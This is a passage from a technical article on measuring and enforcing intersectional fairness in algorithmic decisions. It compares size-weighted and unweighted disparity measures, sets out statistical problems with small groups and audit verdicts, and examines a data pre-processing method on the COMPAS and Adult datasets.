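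Even rejecting every Black woman would barely change the size-weighted measure. The largest gap, still that of white men, would rise from 0.022 to 0.023, and the gap for Black women would be 0.004. Differential fairness, by contrast, would become infinite.

A limit $\gamma$ allows the rate for a group with population share $\pi_g$ to differ from the overall rate by up to $\gamma/\pi_g$. If $\gamma$ is 0.005, the rate for a group with half the population may differ by up to one percentage point, for a group with a tenth by up to five points, and for a group with 1% by up to 50 points.

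### The case for weighting

Kearns and colleagues weight each gap by group size for statistical reasons. A size-weighted gap is a difference between two shares of the whole population, so every record in the sample helps estimate it. Their Theorem 2.11 bounds the estimation error for all groups at once. The bound depends on the total sample size and the complexity of the classifiers and group rules, not on the size of the smallest group. They note that the data needed for all groups grow only in proportion to the number of attributes, although each new two-valued attribute doubles the number of groups.

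The unweighted measures offer no such protection. The corresponding theorem for differential fairness requires enough data in every combination. In *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment*, Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues (2026) justify the weight by the scarcity of such data.

Weighting also limits overfitting, in which a constraint fits accidents of the sample. Any imperfect classifier looks unfair to the group of people it happened to misclassify, so a fairness requirement cannot cover every conceivable group. Very small groups cause a similar problem even when the designer lists them in advance. Lee, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *COVAriance-Induced Fairness Gap Penalty for Subgroup-Fair Clustering*, illustrate this with clustering, which sorts people by similarity, such as customers into segments. Their criterion requires each protected group to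 be spread over the clusters in the same proportions as the population. A group with one member cannot be spread, so if the population is split evenly between two clusters, the group's unweighted gap is 1 whichever cluster that person is in. Weighting reduces the gap to $1/n$ for a population of $n$.

Ratios fail in the same way. One of the datasets in that paper has combinations with fewer than ten members, and the method makes ten clusters. At least one cluster must therefore have no members from any given one of these combinations, so the ratio of the lowest to the highest rate is zero however the algorithm assigns people.

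Constraints on tiny groups may not reduce disparities for those groups. *Doubly-Regressing Approach for Subgroup Fairness* compared a constrained model with an unconstrained one on new data. The constraint consistently reduced disparities for large groups. For small groups, the changes varied widely and centred on zero or a slight worsening.

### The case against weighting

Molina and Loiseau object that size weighting permits very high unfairness towards tiny groups, which is the opposite of what most people want from an intersectional measure. *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness* rejects the weighting because it discounts the minorities that a definition should protect. The paper grants that a utilitarian could defend the weighting, because reducing unfairness for a large group helps more people, but argues that adding up welfare in this way can leave many people badly off.

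The statistical advantage of weighting gaps by group size is also smaller than it looks. In a sample of 1,000 people that includes ten Black women, the standard error of their selection rate is about 15 percentage points, which makes the rate nearly useless. The standard error of their size-weighted gap is only about 0.0015, but the gap itself is 0.0011, because weighting divides both the estimate and its error by 100. The designer can tell that few people are affected but still knows almost nothing about how the system treats Black women.

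The choice also affects what a trained model does. *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness* trained neural networks on COMPAS with a penalty for one measure or the other, using the same training method for both:

| Network trained on COMPAS | Accuracy | $\epsilon$ | Largest size-weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness penalty | 70.0% | 0.897 | 0.062 |
| Penalty on the size-weighted gap | 69.0% | 0.825 | 0.017 |
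| Penalty on $\epsilon$ | 68.6% | 0.207 | 0.015 |

Penalising the size-weighted gap reduced that gap by almost three-quarters but left the worst ratio nearly unchanged. Penalising $\epsilon$ reduced both, but lowered accuracy by another 0.4 points. The contrast was weaker on US census data with three attributes. Penalising $\epsilon$ reduced it from 2.12 to 1.60, which still allows a fivefold ratio between two groups, and lowered accuracy by 2.8 points. Penalising the size-weighted gap reduced $\epsilon$ to 1.84 and lowered accuracy by 0.4 points.

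The disagreement comes partly from different aims. Kearns and colleagues want to stop anyone from hiding discrimination in one of an enormous number of possible groups, so they need a way to disregard groups too small to judge. *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness* addresses two or three attributes, usually with four to 32 combinations, and collecting enough data on each combination is often feasible. Grazioso and colleagues also list the combinations explicitly and compare them as ordinary groups.

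For a short list, an unweighted measure with a stated minimum group size is the better choice. Kearns and colleagues point out that their $\gamma$ controls both the share of the population one may ignore and the gap one may permit. A designer can set these separately, for example by allowing no group above 1% of the population to differ from the overall rate by more than five points. Groups below the minimum then appear on a list of exclusions that people can ask about, whereas under a single $\gamma$ they appear to have passed. Němeček and colleagues, who use size-weighted measures, concede that their approach neglects small groups and is therefore an inadequate remedy for intersectional bias, but they still see value in checking every group the data can support.

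### How small weighted gaps add up

Size weighting has a second cost, which falls on large groups. Let $W$ be a group made up of whole combinations, such as all women. The size-weighted gaps of its combinations, with their signs, add up exactly to its own:

$$\pi_W\,(r - r_W) = \sum_{s\in W}\pi_s\,(r - r_s).$$

If every combination in $W$ has a small gap in the same direction, the total can be large. The averaging argument rules this out for an unweighted measure.

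*Doubly-Regressing Approach for Subgroup Fairness* gives an example with 40 people in four combinations of ten. The approval rate is 0.9 for both combinations with one value of the first attribute and 0.1 for both with the other value, so the overall rate is 0.5. Each combination contains a quarter of the people and differs from the overall rate by 0.4, which gives a size-weighted gap of 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.1. Each value of the first attribute covers half the people, so its weighted gap is 0.2. The paper compares the 0.1 with a disparity of 0.4, but the 0.4 is unweighted. When both figures are weighted, the gap only doubles. Even so, approval rates for the two values of the attribute differ by 80 percentage points.

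The increase can be far larger with more attributes. Lee and colleagues consider 256 people, one for each combination of eight two-valued attributes. Everyone with one value of the first attribute goes into one cluster, and everyone else goes into the other. The first attribute determines each person's cluster, but each combination's size-weighted gap is only 1/256. The gap for the attribute is the sum of 128 of these, or 1/2. As more attributes are added, the gap for each combination approaches zero, while the gap for the first attribute stays at 1/2.

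A mild version of this occurs in real data. On the COMPAS dataset, *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness* found a largest size-weighted gap of 0.0604 across combinations of race and gender, but 0.0656 for gender alone. Differential fairness was higher for the combinations (1.32) than for gender alone (0.93), as its theorem requires.

A measure can weight groups by size and still preserve the guarantee. Mutual information does this, and its value for gender can never exceed its value for gender and race together, because also knowing someone's race cannot reduce what the attributes reveal about the outcome. In the test case, the value is 0.0042 for gender and 0.0085 for gender and race together. Adding up the absolute size-weighted gaps of all combinations, as Lee and colleagues do in a supplementary comparison, also preserves the guarantee. The guarantee fails when the measure keeps only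 the largest weighted gap, because the result then doesn't reflect how many other combinations have a gap in the same direction.

### Constraining combinations and single attributes together

A designer could make up for the addition by tightening the limit on combinations. With ten two-valued attributes, each single-attribute group contains 512 combinations, so guaranteeing a limit of $\gamma$ for it would require a limit of $\gamma/512$ for each combination. It is much simpler to add the 20 single-attribute groups to the 1,024 combinations and apply $\gamma$ to all of them. Lee and colleagues do this by taking the larger of two gaps:

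$$\Delta_{\text{both}} = \max\{\Delta_{\text{combinations}},\; \Delta_{\text{single attributes}}\}.$$

They also extend it to groups that fix two or more attributes and leave the rest open.

*Doubly-Regressing Approach for Subgroup Fairness* reaches the same design without size weights. It drops combinations below a minimum size, so the remaining ones no longer include all women or all Black people. It therefore adds every single-attribute group to the list and recommends adding every group that fixes two attributes. Its statistical bound helps justify the longer list, because the error depends mainly on the size of the smallest group included and only logarithmically on the number of groups. The paper also argues that a system that treats most combinations fairly but disadvantages women as a whole would be hard to justify to the public.

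Experiments in both papers support the extra constraints. When *Doubly-Regressing Approach for Subgroup Fairness* left out the single-attribute groups, parity on single attributes could worsen even though the combinations met their limit. Leaving out the two-attribute groups did slight harm. Lee and colleagues tested an extreme case using data on 1,994 US communities, with 18 two-valued attributes based on racial make-up. Only 1,180 of the 262,144 possible combinations occur, and these contain fewer than two communities on average. Adding the single attributes and pairs to the constraint substantially reduced the gaps at those levels and slightly increased the gap for full combinations. The two papers share several authors at Seoul National University, so their findings are not independent.

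The extra constraints are redundant if every combination already has an equally tight, unweighted limit. They are necessary when the measure keeps only the largest gap after weighting by group size, or when the list omits small groups. They are also a useful safeguard when the combinations are so small that a limit met in the training data may not hold for new applicants.

### Which measure suits which purpose

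| Purpose | Suitable measure | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Checking a ratio rule such as the four-fifths rule | Lowest selection rate divided by highest | One very small group can determine the result |
| Protecting every group on a short list, including minorities, on all outcomes | Differential fairness | Needs enough people in each group, and is infinite if any group's rate for an outcome is zero while another's is not |
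| Measuring what a model adds to the disparity in its data | Bias amplification | Accepts past disparities |
| Searching a very large class for groups where many people are affected | Size-weighted gap or Maximum Subgroup Discrepancy | Allows severe treatment of small groups, and single attributes need their own limits |
| Summarising disparity when attributes are continuous or very numerous | Probabilistic version of the log ratio | The tolerated comparisons may all involve the same minority |
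| Training a model with many groups and more than two outcomes | Mutual information | An average that can hide a small group and has no natural threshold |

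## Estimating disparities when some groups are small

Every measure so far assumes that the groups' rates are known, but an auditor usually has to estimate them from a sample. Suppose a tool selects 40% of each of the 14 combinations of sex and race, and the auditor has data on 25 people from each. The standard error of one group's rate, which is the typical size of its chance error, is √(0.4 × 0.6/25), or about 0.10. On average, the highest of the 14 estimates exceeds the lowest by about 0.33, even though the true rates are equal. Typical extremes are 57% and 23%. The ratio of the lower to the higher is about 0.4, so the tool would seem to fall far short of the 0.8 required by the four-fifths rule.

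The rates describe exactly what happened to these 350 people. Error arises when the auditor uses them to estimate how the tool treats such people in general, which a constraint on future decisions requires.

The same 350 people show less apparent disparity when the auditor divides them less finely:

| Comparison | Groups | People in each | Standard error | Expected largest gap, with no true gap |
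|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 2 | 175 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Race | 7 | 50 | 0.07 | 0.19 |
| Sex and race | 14 | 25 | 0.10 | 0.33 |

A joint check therefore tends to show a larger disparity than a univariate one, even if the tool treats everyone alike. Larger samples reduce the effect slowly. With 400 people in each of the 14 groups, the typical ratio of lowest to highest is still only 0.81.

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, show that the problem is general. Measures of disparity count any spread between groups, so chance errors in either direction push them up. In simulations that divided 5,000 people into between five and 150 groups, all six measures tested, including the largest difference and the largest ratio, were too high on average. A designer who trusts these estimates may give up accuracy to remove a disparity that doesn't exist, or may conclude that a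 system is less fair by language than by age only because there are more languages than age groups.

### Correcting a measure of spread

For one measure, the variance of the groups' rates, the bias has an exact formula. With $K$ groups and a standard error of $\sigma_k$ for group $k$,

$$\text{expected observed variance} = \text{true variance} + \frac{1}{K}\sum_k \sigma_k^2 .$$

In the example, the true variance is zero, so the expected observed variance of 0.0096 comes entirely from sampling error. Lum and colleagues estimate the variance due to sampling error from the data and subtract it from the observed variance.

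Auditors often compute an interval for such a figure by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing new samples at random from the original one and recomputing the figure each time. That fails here because each new sample adds a second round of chance error. In simulations with 100 groups averaging 50 people and no true disparity, 95% bootstrap intervals missed the true variance in all 1,000 runs, even with the correction. After both rounds of error were subtracted, the intervals contained the true variance in over 99% of runs, and in at least 93% when the true rates differed. On the Adult dataset of US census records, the ordinary intervals excluded zero variation in a model's true positive rate by race and by age, whereas the doubly corrected intervals included it.

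The corrected variance is a good way to tell whether rates vary across groups at all, but it doesn't identify the group that fares worst. An auditor has to know which group that is to apply the four-fifths rule or to help its members.

### Empty groups and undetectable harm

Adding attributes soon produces groups with very few people. *Bayesian Modeling of Intersectional Fairness* (Foulds, Islam and colleagues, 2018) reports that the smallest group in the Adult dataset has 9,216 people when gender is the only attribute, 963 when nationality is added, and five when race is added as well. If a group of five has a true selection rate of 40%, there is an 8% chance that the tool selects none of them, which makes the log ratio of selection rates infinite.

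An empty group has no rate, so the highest and lowest rates across all groups are undefined, as Molina and Loiseau point out. If the invented lender's 1,000 applicants fell at random into 1,024 equally common combinations, about 385 would be empty. Software that skips empty groups reports the worst of the remaining ones, even though the worst-treated group may be among those it skipped.

Real harm is also hard to detect in small samples. Suppose the tool selects 40% of other applicants but only 25% of one group, which has 25 members in the sample. A test at the usual 5% level, comparing that group's rate with the known 40%, detects the difference in only about 21% of such samples.

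When a group is small enough, a statistical test cannot find that a system disadvantages it, whatever the outcome. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) calculates how many members of a group a system must reject before its test finds a disadvantage. In a group of ten, the system must reject six if it rejects 30% of people overall, and nine if it rejects 50%. If it rejects 90%, the group must have at least 35 members, and in a group of 35 the system must reject everyone. A system that treated those 35 people like everyone else would still reject all of them about 2.5% of the time, which is roughly the threshold for one side of a two-sided 5% test. The paper calls group sizes below this minimum the "no-power" zone. This limitation matters most for scarce benefits. For example, a university that refuses 90% of applicants could refuse every member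 of a group of 30 without triggering the test.

### Intervals and tests for each group

The simplest remedy is to report an interval for each group instead of a single rate. The textbook formula, the rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, is unreliable for small groups. If a tool selects all five members of a group, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval is 100% to 100%. Wilson's interval avoids this problem and gives 57% to 100%. For the 17 Native American women in DCWP's first example, seven of whom the tool selected, Wilson's interval is 22% to 64%.

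Ferrara and colleagues choose a method based on the amount of data. They compare each group with everyone else, which gives four counts: people selected and rejected, inside and outside the group. If every count is at least 30, they treat the estimated gap as normally distributed and compute its interval from a formula. Otherwise they use Bayesian inference. They start from a flat prior, which treats all values of the four underlying probabilities as equally plausible. They then draw many sets of probabilities consistent with the observed counts and use the middle 95% of the resulting gaps as the interval. In both cases they report a violation if the interval excludes zero.

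The Bayesian version is somewhat lenient about evidence in very small groups. When the ordinary rejection rate is 30%, it requires only six rejections among ten people. Six or more would happen by chance 4.7% of the time, almost double the 2.5% that one side of a 5% test should allow. An exact binomial test would require seven.

A bigger limitation is that the test shows only whether a gap differs from zero. In a group of 100,000 people, it will detect a gap of half a percentage point, whether or not a gap that size matters. An auditor with a tolerance in mind should compare the interval with that tolerance.

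Testing many groups makes false alarms more likely. If no disparity exists and an auditor runs 14 independent tests at the 5% level, the auditor will find at least one apparent violation about half the time. The Bonferroni correction divides the level by the number of tests, which keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues, 2024) suggests this correction for groups with independent membership and says that overlapping groups need more care. The 5% bound still holds for overlapping groups, such as women and Black women, but the correction may be stricter than necessary. The less strict Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false alarms among flagged groups, assuming that the tests are independent or positively related.

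Any correction for multiple tests makes real harm harder to detect. For the group of 25 with a selection rate of 25%, correcting for 14 tests lowers the chance of detection from 21% to 3%. An 80% chance of detecting the gap requires about 80 members without the correction and about 140 with it.

### Who bears the burden of proof

Because detection is so unlikely, it matters a great deal what the auditor concludes when a test finds nothing. Himmelreich and colleagues contrast two rules, both of which require a model to reach some minimum performance $c$ in every group. Their "optimist" presumes the model does so until the data show otherwise, while their "pessimist" presumes it does not. Suppose a model is right about 80% of a group of 25. Ignoring corrections for multiple tests, the optimist accepts the model for any minimum up to 93%, the top of the group's interval, and the pessimist only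 up to 67%, the bottom. With 2,500 people, these limits are 81% and 79%, so the choice of rule hardly matters.

The optimist's rule can reward developers for not collecting data, because a developer with no data on a group will never have to reject the presumption. Himmelreich and colleagues tested this by training models on growing shares of 18 datasets. As they restored data on the critical group, the optimist's score mostly rose, and the models' accuracy tended to rise too. This is some reassurance about developers who retrain their models, but more data brings no such improvement when an auditor is testing a finished model.

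Size-weighted gaps create a similar incentive. In the paper's example, a model's performance is 0.15 for one group and 0.85 overall. If new data raise the group's share of the sample from 1% to 20%, its weighted gap rises from 0.007 to 0.14, even if the model treats everyone as before. (The paper misprints the second figure as 0.014.)

The pessimist's rule is the safer default where a wrong decision does serious harm. Applied strictly, though, it would block any system that serves a very small group, so anyone using it needs a way to estimate disparities more precisely from the same data.

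### Borrowing information from other groups

Bayesian smoothing adds a few imaginary people to every group. If $N_s$ is the size of group $s$ and $N_{y,s}$ is the number of its members who received outcome $y$, the smoothed estimate for a decision with two outcomes is

$$\frac{N_{y,s} + \alpha}{N_s + 2\alpha}.$$

With $\alpha = 1$, seven selections out of 17 become 8/19, or 42%, and an empty group gets a rate of 50%. No rate is zero or undefined. The method assumes that groups with little data have rates near 50%, which is a poor guess for a tool that selects 10% of applicants, because an empty group would then appear to be the most favoured.

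Molina and Loiseau accept that the smoothed estimate approaches the true disparity as data accumulate, but warn that in small samples it can reflect the prior more than the data. Suppose, as an extreme case, that every group has one member, and the tool selects some of them and rejects others. If the auditor chooses $\alpha = 1$, the smoothed rates are 2/3 and 1/3, so the largest log ratio is 0.69. If the auditor chooses $\alpha = 0.1$, the same data give a largest log ratio of 2.40.

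Foulds and colleagues propose a hierarchical model as a better source for the prior. The model first predicts each group's rate from the group's separate attributes, using one coefficient for each value, such as "woman" or "Black". It then lets the group's rate differ from that prediction, and it learns how large these differences typically are. The smaller a group is, the more its estimate relies on the prediction rather than on the group's own data.

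Foulds and colleagues scored several models on how well they predicted outcomes in each group of a separate test set; scores closer to zero are better. With a tenth of Adult's training data, raw group rates scored −0.458, the hierarchical model −0.438 and a Bayesian neural network −0.431. With all the training data, the three were within 0.008 of one another. No model was best in every case, so the researchers also averaged the models, weighting each by how well it explained the data. The average scored −0.444 on the small Adult sample, better than the raw rates but worse than the best single models.

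The hierarchical model assumes that a small group is treated as its separate attributes suggest, so it pulls the group's estimate towards what the univariate figures would predict. This is a problem for a joint constraint, because if a tool disadvantages a small group only through the combination of attributes, the model will understate the harm until the group has enough data to outweigh the assumption. Its estimates are useful for finding groups to examine more closely, but they are weak evidence that a group is not disadvantaged.

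Molina and Loiseau make a related compromise by grouping attributes. A greedy procedure joins attributes into blocks based on how strongly they depend on one another. The auditor estimates the rate for every combination within a block, then adds the blocks' log-ratio disparities as if the blocks were independent. With ten two-valued attributes grouped into five pairs, the auditor estimates 20 rates instead of 1,024. In a sample of 1,000 people, each rate would be based on about 250 if the combinations within each pair were equally common.

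They tested the idea on samples of 100 to 2,000 people from 2,458,285 US census records with eight protected attributes. In these tests, grouping the attributes improved the approximation of joint unfairness. The procedure still assumes that the blocks are independent, both in the population and among people with the same outcome, so it can miss a harmful pattern that involves attributes from different blocks.

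Merging categories is cruder and very common. Foulds and colleagues themselves used versions of Adult and COMPAS that grouped Native Americans with "other". Merging assumes that the combined groups have similar rates. If two groups of 20 have rates near 40%, merging them makes the estimates more accurate only if the true rates differ by less than about 15 percentage points. For two groups of 200, the threshold is about five points, so there is much less reason to merge them.

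### What a larger sample guarantees

More data is the only remedy that doesn't depend on assumptions about how groups resemble each other, although the sample still has to represent the people the system will be used on. By Hoeffding's inequality, testing a finished system on about 1,270 new people from each of 14 groups is enough to estimate all the groups' rates within five percentage points with 95% confidence, whatever the true rates are. That is roughly 17,700 people in total if the groups are equally common, and far more if one of them makes up 1% of applicants.

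Proposition 3 of Calmon and colleagues gives a guarantee before anyone collects new data. Their method uses a sample of $n$ records to decide how to alter a dataset so that every group's outcome rate stays within a tolerance $\epsilon$ of the target. The proposition states that, with probability $1-\beta$, the same alterations applied to new people from the same population keep the distance within

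$$\epsilon + O\left(\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\log\frac{n}{\beta}}\right).$$

The guarantee requires the probability of every pair of group and outcome, such as "Black woman, approved", to stay above some fixed positive number. The reason is that the distance is a ratio. If the sample should contain one approved Black woman on average, it could easily contain none or two, and the estimated rate would then be zero or double the true one. The proof shows the dependence explicitly. The ratio of a group's true rate to the target is at most $(1+\epsilon)e^h$, where

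$$h = \sqrt{\frac{3}{nc}\left[m\ln\frac{e(n+m)}{m} + \ln\frac{1}{\beta}\right]},$$

The rarest pair has probability $c$, and $m$ is the number of combinations of features, protected attributes and outcomes. In a dataset of $n$ people, the expected number in the rarest pair is $nc$. If a designer adds attributes as the dataset grows, $nc$ may never increase, in which case the bound never tightens.

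The bound is very loose as a practical guarantee. The paper's criminal justice experiment had about 5,000 records and 144 combinations. If the rarest pair made up 5% of the records, $h$ would be about 2.8, which loosens the upper limit by a factor of 17. The sample would also be too small to meet the proof's conditions. Reducing $h$ to 0.1 would take more than ten million records. The actual error is probably far smaller than the bound, and a designer can measure it by checking the altered data against held-out records.

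Calmon and colleagues advise clustering categories when data are limited. They add that if a group has too few records to verify discrimination, controlling discrimination for that group may not be meaningful.

### Counting only what noise cannot explain

*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) computes a score from the interval. A group's "significant excess" is the distance from zero to the nearer end of the interval for its gap, or zero if the interval contains zero. If a group is 15 points behind everyone else and the interval runs from 5 to 25 points behind, the excess is 5. If the interval runs from 5 points ahead to 35 behind, the excess is zero. The overall score is the average excess across all groups. It uses the intervals of Ferrara and colleagues and does not correct for multiple tests.

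The paper also applies the same idea during model training, through a penalty called SAFER that mostly ignores gaps that chance could explain. The table compares SAFER with an ordinary penalty on squared gaps in true positive rates. For each method, it shows the setting with the lowest log loss (a measure of prediction error) among those that at least halved the excess of an unconstrained model.

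| Dataset | Groups | Training examples with a positive label, per group | Excess, unconstrained | Excess, SAFER | Log loss, SAFER | Log loss, ordinary penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 228 | 5 | 0.0201 | 0.0097 | 0.383 | 0.411 |
| COMPAS | 35 | 36 | 0.1292 | 0.0510 | 0.625 | 0.634 |
| German Credit | 32 | 11 | 0.0013 | 0.0006 | 0.535 | 0.536 |
| Taiwan Credit | 285 | 12 | 0.0060 | 0.0021 | 0.448 | 0.453 |
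| ACS Coverage | 71 | 104 | 0.0904 | 0.0236 | 0.520 | 0.522 |

SAFER has the lower log loss on every dataset, and its advantage is largest on Adult, where groups are smallest. The comparison favours SAFER somewhat, because it was built to reduce the excess. On German Credit the difference is within the margin of error, and there was almost nothing to correct, because the unconstrained model had on average only 0.3 statistically certified violations among 31 groups. Trying to correct noise made predictions worse on that dataset. With the significance threshold removed, strong regularisation raised log loss from about 0.53 to 0.69, which is what a model gets by giving everyone a 50% chance.

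A score of zero shows only that the test could not certify a gap from the sample. In simulated data that always had a true gap of 15 percentage points, the test certified it in about 9% of runs when the group had five people with a positive label, 52% with 30 and 95% with 120. SAFER makes little correction for groups whose gaps it cannot certify, so a small group may get little direct help from it.

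The score can also improve without any change in the model. A smaller test set widens the intervals and lowers the excess. Adding tiny groups lowers the average. If ten groups each have an excess of 0.05, the score is 0.05, but adding 90 uncertifiable groups, each with an excess of zero, lowers it to 0.005. Scores are therefore comparable between models only when they are computed on the same test data and the same list of groups. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* recommends publishing the raw gaps, intervals and group sizes next to the score, and treating an uncertified group as unresolved.

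### Reporting "no disparity found" and "too little data"

An audit can build that advice into its verdicts. Before seeing any outcomes, the auditor fixes the limit, the reference group and a confidence level corrected for the number of comparisons. Picking the highest-scoring group as the reference afterwards would bring back part of the upward bias. The interval then determines what the auditor reports:

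| Interval for the group | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Entirely beyond the limit | Disparity found |
| Entirely within the limit | No disparity beyond the limit found |
| Includes the limit | Too little data, with the group's size and the smallest disparity that the sample could have shown |
| None, because the group is empty | No data |

Here is the rule applied to four of the comparisons in DCWP's first example, with a limit of 0.8 on the ratio of selection rates. The calculations assume that the employer chose white men and men as the reference groups in advance and corrected for 14 comparisons.

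| Comparison | Ratio | Corrected 95% interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women with men | 0.98 | 0.87 to 1.11 | No disparity beyond the limit found |
| Black men with white men | 0.81 | 0.62 to 1.05 | Too little data |
| Black women with white men | 0.88 | 0.66 to 1.16 | Too little data |
| Native American women with white men | 0.79 | 0.34 to 1.86 | Too little data |

Based on the ratios alone, Black men pass the four-fifths test and Native American women fail it, but the data don't support either conclusion. Even with ten times as many applicants and the same selection rates, the interval for Black men would be 0.74 to 0.88, which includes the limit of 0.8. With a ratio this close to the limit, the employer should not wait for certainty before looking for the requirement that lowers it.

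The sample can detect a much smaller disparity for Black men than for Native American women. It would have shown a breach for Black men if the tool had selected 68 or fewer of the 226, instead of 95. For Native American women, the tool would have had to select at most one of the 17. Outcome data provide almost no evidence about a group that small, so the evidence has to come from other sources, such as the features the tool uses and the individual applications it rejected.

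## Enforcing the constraints when every combination can be listed

After an audit finds a disparity, the designer has to change the system so that it meets the limit. With two or three protected attributes, the designer can list every combination, write a constraint for each and impose the constraints at one of three stages. Pre-processing changes the data before training. In-processing changes the training itself. Post-processing keeps the trained model and changes how its scores become decisions.

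Suppose the invented lender wants to raise its approval rate for Black women from 35% to 50%, which takes 30 more approvals. It could relabel 30 past refusals as approvals and train a new model on the altered records. It could add a training penalty that grows as Black women's approval rate falls further behind. Or it could keep its model and lower the score that Black women need for a loan.

Pre-processing works with any model the lender later chooses. But as Yang, Huang and Chang point out, equal rates in the training data do not always produce equal rates in the model's decisions. In-processing controls those decisions more directly but requires access to the training code. Post-processing needs no retraining, but in its simplest form the system needs each applicant's race and gender when it makes a decision.

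### A randomised change to the data

The method of Calmon and colleagues pre-processes the data. Each record contains protected attributes $D$, other features $X$ and an outcome $Y$. For every kind of record, the method chooses the probability of turning it into each other kind. For example, it might leave records of one kind unchanged 80% of the time and switch their outcome the other 20%. It never changes the protected attributes.

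The method chooses these probabilities to solve

$$\min \; \Delta\big(p_{\hat X,\hat Y},\; p_{X,Y}\big)$$

subject to the reference or pairwise discrimination constraint on $\hat Y$, and to

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\delta\big((x,y),(\hat X,\hat Y)\big)\,\big|\, d,x,y\big] \le c \quad \text{for every } d, x, y.$$

Hats mark the altered values. The objective $\Delta$ measures how much the altered dataset as a whole differs from the original. Minimizing it is meant to make a model trained on one resemble a model trained on the other. The last line is the distortion constraint. The designer assigns a penalty $\delta$ to every possible change, and the expected penalty for each kind of record must stay within a limit $c$.

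Without the distortion constraint, the method could replace each person's features and outcome with those of a random member of the population. The dataset's overall distribution would stay the same and outcomes would no longer depend on race or gender, but the lender would judge each applicant on someone else's credit record. The constraint limits distortion separately for each kind of record, because a limit on the average over everyone would permit drastic changes to a few rare records.

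The problem is convex, so a standard solver can find the globally best solution. The unknowns are the probabilities of each change. Group outcome rates, expected distortion and the altered dataset's distribution are all weighted sums of those unknowns. With the ratio distance, the discrimination and distortion limits are therefore linear inequalities, and the usual choices of $\Delta$ are convex. Convexity depends on randomisation, because if every record of one kind had to become exactly one other kind, the possible solutions would be discrete.

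The number of unknowns depends on the features as well as the protected attributes. In the criminal justice experiment, 18 combinations of features and two outcomes make 36 kinds of record. Each of the four groups needs a probability for keeping each kind of record unchanged and for changing it into each other kind, so there are 4 × 36 × 36 = 5,184 unknowns. With ten two-valued protected attributes, there would be 1.3 million. Having ten times as many feature combinations multiplies the unknowns by 100, so the method suits data with a few coarse categories.

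### What the method changed in the recidivism data

The experiment used about 5,000 COMPAS records published by the news organisation ProPublica. The features were age, number of prior crimes and severity of the charge, each in two or three categories. The constraint was pairwise and joint, with $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $c = 0.5$. Moving a person to the next category of age or prior crimes carried a penalty of 1. Skipping a category, or changing "did not reoffend" to "reoffended", carried a penalty of 10,000, which practically ruled out both changes.

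The method could barely raise white women's rate of 36.7%, so no other group's rate could exceed 1.1 × 36.7% = 40.4%. African-American women's rate was already below this limit, and the method lowered the rate for both groups of men to exactly 40.4%.

Calmon and colleagues do not report the size of each group, which we need to work out which of these changes univariate constraints would have required. The table therefore assumes 2,500 African-American men, 1,500 white men and 500 women of each race. The last column contains the published rates. We calculated the two univariate columns, which show a solution that changes as few outcomes as possible.

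| Recorded reoffending rate | Original | Race constraint only | Separate race and gender constraints | Joint constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| African-American men | 59.3% | 46.8% | 41.1% | 40.4% |
| White men | 43.0% | 43.0% | 43.0% | 40.4% |
| African-American women | 39.3% | 39.3% | 39.3% | 39.3% |
| White women | 36.7% | 36.7% | 36.7% | 36.7% |
| Highest rate divided by lowest | 1.62 | 1.28 | 1.17 | 1.10 |
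| Outcomes changed, of 5,000 | 0 | about 310 | about 455 | about 510 |

Only the joint constraint requires a lower rate for white men. A race constraint doesn't, because white defendants already have the lower rate of the two races. A gender constraint requires men's overall rate to fall from 53.2% to 41.8% but doesn't specify which men. Lowering white men's rate to 12.6% and leaving African-American men's at 59.3% would also satisfy it, but the distortion budget doesn't allow so large a change. Neither univariate constraint compares white men with white women, whose rates have a ratio of 1.17.

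With these assumed sizes, separate constraints already account for about nine-tenths of the changes because the original gaps add up. African-American men belong to the group with the highest rate on each attribute, so lowering their rate narrows both gaps.

Among young African-American men who had reoffended, the published transformation left most records unchanged. Its most common change switched the outcome to "did not reoffend", and the next most common moved the person from the under-25 category to the 25–45 category. It made the same changes less often for young white men. As a side effect, recorded reoffending rose among middle-aged white men with one to three prior crimes, because the transformation moved some young reoffenders into that group.

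These changes affect only the records, so the number of people who reoffended stays the same. If the records are accurate, a model trained on the altered data will underestimate the risk for men, especially African-American men. If unequal policing inflated the records, the same change may correct an error. Calmon and colleagues do not address whether the records are accurate, and the optimisation cannot be used to find out.

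The second experiment, on incomes in the Adult dataset, used the reference form with $\epsilon = 0.15$. Here the method could raise low rates. It increased the share of women recorded as having a high income, most of all among educated older women, and reduced the share of men with such a record by much less. Racial minorities got smaller increases than women, partly because that group includes men.

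### When the limits leave no solution

A tight distortion budget can make the discrimination limit impossible to meet. Let $\kappa$ be the cost of changing "reoffended" to "did not reoffend". Within a budget of $c$, the method can change at most a share $c/\kappa$ of the reoffenders in any group. African-American men's rate can then fall no lower than $0.593(1 - c/\kappa)$, while white women's stays at 0.367. The smallest tolerance that both limits permit is

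$$\epsilon_{\min} = \frac{0.593\,(1 - c/\kappa)}{0.367} - 1.$$

Calmon and colleagues give the cost as 2, but their results fit a cost of 1. With $c = 0.25$, they stopped finding solutions at a tolerance of around 0.2. The formula gives 0.21 for a cost of 1 and 0.41 for a cost of 2. A cost of 2 would also have made the main experiment impossible, since a budget of 0.5 would have kept African-American men's rate at 44.5% or higher. At the other end, a tolerance above 0.62 requires no changes, because the original rates already comply. (The paper puts this point at 0.59.)

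Separate constraints are easier to satisfy than joint ones. With the group sizes assumed above and the same budget of 0.25, they can be met with a tolerance as low as about 0.12. African-American men's rate still cannot fall below 44.5%, but lowering white men's rate can bring the average for all men within the limit. A joint constraint does not allow one group to compensate for another.

A designer who finds no solution can raise the budget, loosen the tolerance or reduce the penalty for raising the lower rates. The last option is attractive for loans, where a higher rate benefits the group, but in the recidivism data it would mean recording women who did not reoffend as reoffenders.

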